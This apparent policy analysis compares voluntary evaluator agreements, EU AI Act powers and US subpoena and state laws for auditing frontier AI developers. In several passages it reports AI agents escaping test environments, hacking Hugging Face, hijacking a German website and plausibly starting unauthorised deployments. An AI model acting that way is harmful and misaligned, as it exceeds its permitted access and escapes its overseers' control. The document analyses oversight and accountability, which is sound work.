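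The talks of October 2026 were partly about whether such control would continue. Both companies were still pressing for it on 5 October, but one person familiar with Anthropic's talks with some evaluators told Reuters that by 8 October they appeared to have moved past this demand. OpenAI said that evaluators could at least disclose whether it had made major redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argued that control over access gives the companies leverage even without a veto, because evaluators know that their privileged position "comes at a cost".

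Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions and can tell readers when redactions have weakened the evidence. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. However, Transluce's agreement still bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, for which the public has the fewest other sources. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The committee can act on a finding about an internal-only model, but outsiders won't be able to judge whether it acted well.

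It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from bargaining, because the Hugging Face attack, Altman's pledge and the White House accord all happened between the old contracts and the new ones. Public pressure may have contributed as much as the evaluators' negotiating skill. If so, the terms could get worse when public attention moves elsewhere.

### METR's terms with four companies

METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows what access and information an evaluator could get before that pressure built up. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing.

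METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The draft was meant to notify them rather than to ask for their approval, though METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admitted was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

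Letting companies withdraw silently is a bigger problem for readers. If a fifth company had joined, seen that its results looked bad, and withdrawn, the public would have read the same report about the other four. A voluntary scheme with this rule can make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in the report is accurate. Requiring evaluators to name any company that withdraws would mostly fix this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

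METR openly explained that it accepted such terms because its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. It wrote that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, although readers choosing between their products might have wanted them. METR concluded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

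METR and its partner Redwood Research described a similar influence on their Hugging Face report. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. These admissions suggest that an evaluator may soften a report without any instruction from the company, but not that METR hid its main results. Its pilot report included the unflattering conclusion that the companies' agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments.

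### Government testers without legal powers

Government institutes that lack legal powers must also rely on developers' consent, which has given them considerable access. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The UK institute has tested OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Voluntary access can also reveal serious problems, such as the security flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

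But an institute of this kind can't insist on seeing a model that a company hasn't offered, and a government can block its access even when a company is willing to share a model early. TVN24 reports that the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to the UK institute and lifted the block only in the autumn of 2026.

Secrecy about the terms can also make it harder for developers to take part. In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the framework (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). A company that officials hadn't briefed might have had to decide whether to join without knowing what the review involved.

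### When a company would rather not know

When a developer and an auditor agree the scope of an audit, it works best if the developer wants the answer. OpenAI has good reason to find out whether its largest training run produced a model that cheats, because such a model would be dangerous to OpenAI and a poor product. It has much less reason to pay for an inquiry into whether its executives overruled safety staff. The four assessments fit this pattern, as they cover the behaviour of models and the quality of tests but not the conduct of management.

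The record of earlier voluntary promises is mixed. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was 54%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise privately would have lost points. Even so, the spread suggests that companies will differ in how they carry out a promise signed by the whole industry.

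About a month after the accord, scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling voluntary commitments insufficient. They wanted a new body to set safeguards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents, according to TVN24. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, declined to sign because he thought the recent incidents were mainly engineering errors. But engineering errors are also worth auditing, and a developer that has made many may be the least willing to let an auditor in.

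## The view that the state may compel what is necessary: European Union law

In the spring of 2026, the European Commission wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. After four or five meetings with the company, it still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The two models raised similar worries, but how much European officials could learn about each depended on the company that made it.

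Legal powers would remove this dependence. A regulator can ask every developer the same question, including one that would never invite an auditor in, and can punish a false reply. No company can quietly withdraw when the results look bad. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as promising that from August 2026 "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

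On this view, the words "where necessary" limit the state to demanding what it needs for a task the law has given it, and the state must say what that task is. Officials face the difficulty of judging which records are necessary before they have seen them. EU law partly addresses this by letting the Commission make its demands in stages, so that a poor answer to one justifies a more intrusive one.

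### Requests for information

The AI Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a "provider". The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical talks, which the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as "a first tool of choice". Under the Commission's *Article 91*, the Office "may" hold a structured dialogue before it sends a formal request, but it doesn't have to, so a company can't use the lack of a dialogue as grounds for refusing to answer.

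A request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 of the Act already require the provider to draw up, such as its records of how it tested the model. It can also cover "any additional information" necessary for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. That wording seems broad enough to include internal messages. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, if the panel gives good reasons and the information is necessary and proportionate for its work.

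Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These requirements make speculative requests harder. For example, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI evaluation on 9 July 2026. A request for what the team running that evaluation wrote about it in the following week would have an obvious purpose, but a request for every company message that mentions safety would be hard to defend. Data protection law may narrow even the first request.

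The provider or its representative has the duty to answer. In a company, the duty falls on the people whom the law or the company's statutes authorise to represent it. Lawyers may reply for the company, but it remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

An engineer who saw a model misbehave therefore has no personal duty to tell the Commission. The Commission can ask the company what its engineers saw, and the company must find out, but the answer will come through management and probably through lawyers. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to answer accurately, but it doesn't let an official question the engineer directly and follow up on any hesitation.

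### Evaluations and fines

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may check the provider's compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, from the most advanced models, particularly after the scientific panel has raised a formal alert. The Office doesn't have to request information before using this second ground.

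Suppose a provider reports that its model can't break into a well-defended network, but the logs the Commission requests show that the company stopped each attempt after an hour. More documents won't show what the model could do in a day, so the Office has good reason to call the information insufficient and run the longer test itself. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It must state the purpose of the request and the reasons for it, and it may again hold a dialogue beforehand, now about the company's internal testing and safeguards.

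Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a provider that ignores a request, misleads the Commission or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the substantive rules. If the ceiling for refusals were lower, a company could sometimes save money by hiding a breach. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the correct ceiling for refusals, while *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) incorrectly gives 1% or €7.5 million.

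The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph notes that it can instead accept commitments from the provider and make them binding. These powers work only on a company that wants to keep its European business, because the Commission can't send officials to collect a model's weights from a data centre in Texas. A company that cared more about secrecy than European customers could leave the market.

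### Employee-level access to the model

Article 92 leaves the practical details to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the components and the conditions, including the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds, because a company could otherwise comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

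The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It may include:

- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

The Commission needs only an interface to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in a chat window, but it may well need the weights to check whether someone could remove those refusals by retraining the model. Most voluntary audits give less access than that. METR, for instance, can't see model architecture at Anthropic, but the Commission could demand source code that reveals the architecture if an evaluation depended on it.

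However, "employee" access is narrower here than in the promises Amodei and Altman made in September. The regulation covers access to the model and the machines it runs on, but doesn't mention staff meetings, internal chat or conversations with colleagues. An evaluator with a desk at the company but no right to the weights might hear about a suppressed test result that a Commission expert with full technical access never finds.

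The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' activity. If OpenAI could read the Commission's test questions, it could train the model to pass them, or at least work out what the Commission suspected. But logs also help a company notice that someone has copied its weights. Journalists were already asking in May how the Commission would keep unauthorized people from getting such access, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, offered no specifics. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require, which would hardly justify turning off every security log.

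### Outside experts

The Commission will need help with this work. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Christoph says the unit for the riskiest models is small relative to its mandate. The Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel.

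When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider in question, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert declares their interests and must maintain proper security arrangements throughout the appointment.

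These rules will be awkward to apply because the organisations that know most about testing frontier models learned it by working with the companies. A ban on experts with recent contracts would probably exclude METR, which has had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The regulation instead requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, but allows it to appoint the expert anyway. This is sensible while so few evaluators are qualified, though a company that dislikes a finding will be quick to object that the expert has worked for a competitor.

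The company can object to an expert, giving reasons, but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Under Transluce's voluntary agreement, by comparison, OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who comes in.

### Business secrets

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lists commercial secrecy among the reasons for refusing the Commission. The law protects secrets after the company has handed them over, by restricting who else may see them. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it may require a company to mark the business secrets in each document, justify each claim, and supply a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the information as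 not confidential.

The Commission can also reject a claim of secrecy or decide that an overriding interest favours disclosure. It must then tell the company, which has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can disclose the material only after a reasoned decision.

Companies accused of a breach have a right to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's secrets. Under the regulation, a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted file but can't pass it on to their client, much like a clean team in a merger. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

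This protects the company more than the voluntary audits do, but it serves the public less well in one respect, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish its evaluation findings. METR and Apollo publish reports, with redactions.

### Interviews and inspections

Shortly before the AI Office's powers were due to begin, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission reserved the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. Articles 91 and 92 contain no such right, and they don't allow officials to enter a company's premises either.

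The power to question staff comes from Article 75a, which the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, added to the Act in July 2026. The power applies to AI systems rather than to models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) puts the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

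For those systems, officials can enter the operator's business premises in the Union, examine and copy records, and seal rooms. They can ask staff for oral or written explanations about the subject of the inspection and record the answers. If someone obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police where appropriate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* also limits what national courts may review. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision.

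Articles 67 to 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provide a fuller set of powers over very large platforms and search engines.

| | General-purpose models (AI Act, Articles 91 and 92) | AI systems (AI Act, Article 75a) | Very large platforms (Digital Services Act, Articles 67 to 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must supply information | The provider or its representative | The system's provider or deployer | The platform, and other businesses or professionals likely to know about a suspected breach |
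| Technical access | The model, including source code and weights | The system, with explanations | Explanations of algorithms, IT systems and data handling during an inspection |
| Questions to staff | No power | During an inspection | During an inspection, and in interviews with anyone who consents |
| Entry to premises | No power | Business premises in the Union | Premises of the platform and of other businesses with relevant information |

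The first row would have mattered in the summer of 2026, when, according to KultureGeek, Anthropic's models reached the internet during security tests because its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask Anthropic about this but can't send the request to Irregular. A power like the one in Article 67 would let it ask both companies and compare their answers.

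Even the platform rules don't let the Commission summon an employee for questioning. Article 68 interviews require the person's consent, and the Commission can ask compulsory questions only during an inspection. A similar interview power over model providers would therefore be fairly modest. It would mainly let the Commission hear from employees who are willing to talk but whom the company hasn't chosen to speak for it.

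The Commission might be able to obtain some evidence about a model through Article 75a. An inspection about ChatGPT could produce a document about the underlying model, and the article requires only that such information be used for the purposes of the AI Act, which would seem to include a case about the model. But the inspection would need a genuine question about the product. It would also have to take place in the Union, and most of the people who train OpenAI's and Anthropic's models work in the United States.

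### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance, covers some duties that the Act leaves vague. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. According to Christoph, non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

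Under the safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. Evaluators should get enough time and access, which can include versions of the model with few safeguards and the model's written reasoning. The company includes the evaluators' reports in the safety report it sends to the AI Office, so the Commission may learn of an outside finding without asking for it.

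Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, but its text doesn't specify that outsiders must do so. Signatories to the Code agreed to use outside evaluators. Meta, which didn't sign, can try to show in some other way that its own testing is adequate. Virkkunen therefore slightly overstated the law when she told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Act requires external experts to test very capable models, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

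The Code also mentions staff surveys, though for a different purpose from the survey in Anthropic's risk report. It gives anonymous surveys as one way for a company to check that it has a healthy attitude to risk, for example by asking whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns and know whom to tell. A good result might make an auditor more willing to trust the company's records, but it wouldn't be evidence of what the model can do. The company also runs the survey and so chooses the questions. Whistleblower law gives employees a separate way to report concerns, and the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for them.

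### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its powers within a month. In late August, it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, MLex reported. One group of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor models already on the market, and the other covered copyright and training data.

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had privately briefed the Commission on the summer's hacking incidents before telling the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By 7 September, OpenAI had also sent the Commission a report on a German website that its agents had hijacked in the spring and turned into a bulletin board for other agents. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company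 plans to take (Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*).

Hardwareluxx reports that in October the Commission pressed both companies for details of the incidents because it found their voluntary accounts insufficient. The Commission sent more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press.

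Part of the problem, Virkkunen added, is that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. If the Commission had asked in June whether Claude had ever attacked a real organisation during a test, Anthropic could have answered no in good faith. A request for information can make a company search its records, but only for what the Commission thinks to ask about.

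Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no fine and no finding of a breach.

It is less clear whether the Commission has used its power to demand access. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that nobody had explained what "access" meant. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos before the Commission could compel anything, so these tests may have resulted more from goodwill than from Article 92. The companies may have become more willing to give access because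 of the new powers, the embarrassment of the summer, or both.

### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

The companies could argue that the Act does not apply to a model they were still testing. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that the Act covers providers who place general-purpose models on the Union market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that legal experts therefore doubted that the Act covered the incidents.

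A Commission official disagreed. According to Punto Informatico, the official accepted that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This rule is harder to find in the Act's text, though it sounds reasonable because an attack on a real company does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. One could argue that an escaped model is being tested in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, and accidentally breaking into another company's servers doesn't fit that description well.

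Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the models, as well as from selling or using them. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which would make little sense if the law covered models only after their release.

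This argument is strongest for a model that later goes on sale or is closely related to a product already on the market, and weaker for one that a company never intends to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, suggests that the duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

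The choice between the two arguments matters for safety audits because it affects when the Commission can ask about an unreleased model that has learned to break into networks. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, the Commission can't use Article 91 to ask about the model until it has broken into a network. If the duty to assess risk covers development, the Commission could ask for the test results while the model is still contained. But a developer that permanently kept its best model for its own programmers in California might be able to refuse under either reading, even if it sold a weaker model in Europe.

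## How far American authorities can compel the same information

American authorities would have less trouble reaching a developer in California. Federal and state agencies have broad powers to demand documents and testimony from companies, and narrower powers to enter their premises. But they have mostly lacked a law that gives them authority over dangerous AI capabilities. Three states have passed such laws since 2025, and a bill in Congress would go further.

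### Demands for documents

An American agency usually asks for records with an administrative subpoena, a written order it can issue without first going to a judge. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers had refused to file reports showing how they were obeying an earlier order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Supreme Court sided with the agency and held that a demand for information is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

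The agency doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The Court compared it to a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure that nobody is, and was willing to accept a demand made out of mere "official curiosity". This test is easier to meet than the European test of necessity because the agency doesn't have to show that a less intrusive request would have failed.

Suppose an agency asked a developer for every test, over a six-month period, of whether a particular unreleased model could break into a computer network. The request is definite, and it would clearly be relevant if the agency were responsible for the safety of AI models. A request for everything the company has ever written about safety might be too indefinite, and courts can narrow demands that would badly disrupt a business. For AI, the hard condition to meet is authority, because Congress has not made any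 agency generally responsible for dangerous capabilities. Each agency therefore has to connect its questions to a subject it already regulates, such as consumer protection.

A company must also have a chance to object before it complies. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months, without first being able to ask a judge or other neutral official whether the demand was proper. The Court noted that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until a hearing. Most federal subpoenas easily meet this requirement, because an agency has to ask a court to enforce them.

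This protection can delay an AI audit. A developer that contests a demand for several months may have replaced the model by the time the agency sees the test results.

### Entering a company's premises

The rules are stricter when officials want to enter a business. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a business owner turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court held that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business without consent. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as inspecting every company of a certain type once a year.

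In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law meant to stop trade in stolen car parts. The Court applied an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. Even in these industries, a warrantless inspection is allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant, including over the time, place and scope of a search.

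AI development probably isn't closely regulated yet. The Court in *Patel* listed only four industries that it had put in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It left out hotels, although they needed licences and had to follow sanitation rules. AI developers have so far had to publish plans and file reports, which is arguably less regulation than hotels face.

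The best argument for allowing warrantless inspections of AI developers is that frontier AI may be dangerous. The Court remarked in *Patel* that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and it would be harder to say this of frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive warned in September 2026 that, without a slowdown, AI might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). An industry also doesn't have to be old to qualify for such inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court thought it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never face them just because its regulation was recent.

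If Congress created a detailed inspection scheme for AI developers, courts might therefore accept it. But the exception requires a statute that authorizes inspections, and American AI laws so far rely on reports and private auditors rather than government inspectors. Surprise visits would also matter less at an AI developer than at a junkyard, since most of the evidence is on computers that may be in another state. They would mainly help if officials thought a company was about to delete its logs.

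### The FTC's investigation

The FTC has gone further than any other federal agency in using its general powers on AI developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency was already investigating before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, and that it confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026. A senior official said in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits such acts.

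On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it uses before possible litigation. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because they can show whether a company misled customers about safety. For example, the FTC could compare a company's claim that its agents could not leave their test environment with any logs its engineers had of agents leaving.

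The demands should cover at least some unreleased models, since unreleased models caused several of the incidents. The agency's power to ask about a model is less clear when the model has hurt nobody and the company has made no public claims about it. An act can be unfair under the FTC Act if it is merely likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so the agency could argue that poorly securing a dangerous model is unfair. That argument is weaker for models further removed from consumers.

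The FTC can also question people, which the European Commission can't do when it investigates a general-purpose model. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC Act lets the agency take sworn testimony from anyone who may have relevant information, so it could call an engineer as well as an executive. Witnesses can bring a lawyer and refuse to answer on legal grounds, such as the right not to incriminate themselves.

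The power to demand evidence also extends to other organisations. The investigation includes METR, and Curi's source said that outside AI organisations would receive demands later. The FTC could ask for METR's private reports on companies. That would help the agency but might make companies more careful about what they show an evaluator in confidence.

The FTC can probably compel internal chat as well. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) reports that, in an unrelated study of personalised pricing, the FTC defined "document" to include chats, texts, employees' own devices and material in AI tools such as Claude. If the demands to OpenAI use a similar definition, the FTC can obtain relevant Slack messages that OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot see. Recipients of the pricing orders have 45 days to answer and can petition to limit or quash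 them.

The information an agency obtains depends heavily on its purpose. In an earlier inquiry, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Even excellent answers might not cover whether a model can break into a network.

The current investigation is closer to the subject of a safety audit, but it too is about the companies' conduct. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, and that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. An agency that takes this view has less reason to ask what the next model will be able to do. By 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against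 either company and set no date for the testimony.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that in October told all AI companies to notify the government of incidents immediately. This could get information to officials faster than a subpoena, but a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one. Enforcement probably depends on whether an agency can find a statute that lets it punish a company for not reporting.

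### State laws on AI

The federal government briefly had rules written for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to report how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests, even if a model was still in training. In 2024 officials proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

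California adopted the same computing threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of the law took effect in January 2026, and it applies mainly to "large frontier developers", according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). These are companies that have trained a model above the threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of those risks.

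SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the state some information that the European Commission may struggle to get. But the company writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to demand the tests behind it.

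Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

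Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but lawmakers left that requirement out of SB 53. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These laws will make it easier for developers to choose a credible auditor, but developers can still decline to be audited.

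New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Its final version dropped third-party audits but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it can apply to a model that is not on sale. But a model that a company both trains and uses in California might fall outside it. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and the state's attorney general will also enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk.

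Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must address the internal use of models in their frameworks and regularly send summaries of the risks to the state's emergency management agency. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

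The audits don't begin until January 2028, and they will check only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The White House accord has the same weakness.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who must answer | Unreleased models | Questions to employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Companies training models above the threshold | Covered, even in training | No power |
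| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Covered by summaries of risk from internal use | No power in the Act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Developers that choose an assessment | Depends on the assessment | Depends on the assessment |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Covered if developed or operating in New York | No power in the Act |
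| Illinois Act | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Covered, including internal use | Depends on the auditor's access |
| FTC demands | In use | Anyone with relevant information | Covered if relevant to unfair or deceptive acts | Yes, under oath |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Three tiers of developer | Covered, including internal use | Auditors get access to "personnel" |

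State attorneys general also have general subpoena powers, which they could use to question an engineer if they suspected a violation. These powers are useful for investigating a false report, but only once the attorney general has some reason to think it is false.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* would give auditors explicit access to staff. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four other members. It would place companies that had trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold into three tiers, depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

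A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. The developer would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". This auditor would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, which a compliance audit does not cover, and would report at least every six months.

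Both kinds of auditor would get timely access to records, systems, "personnel" and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. The summary from Trahan's office lists materials, records and assessments for the licensed auditors but omits personnel, which could mislead anyone who reads only the summary. The company would have to grant access or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require individual engineers to answer questions, so auditors would have less power than the FTC to compel answers.

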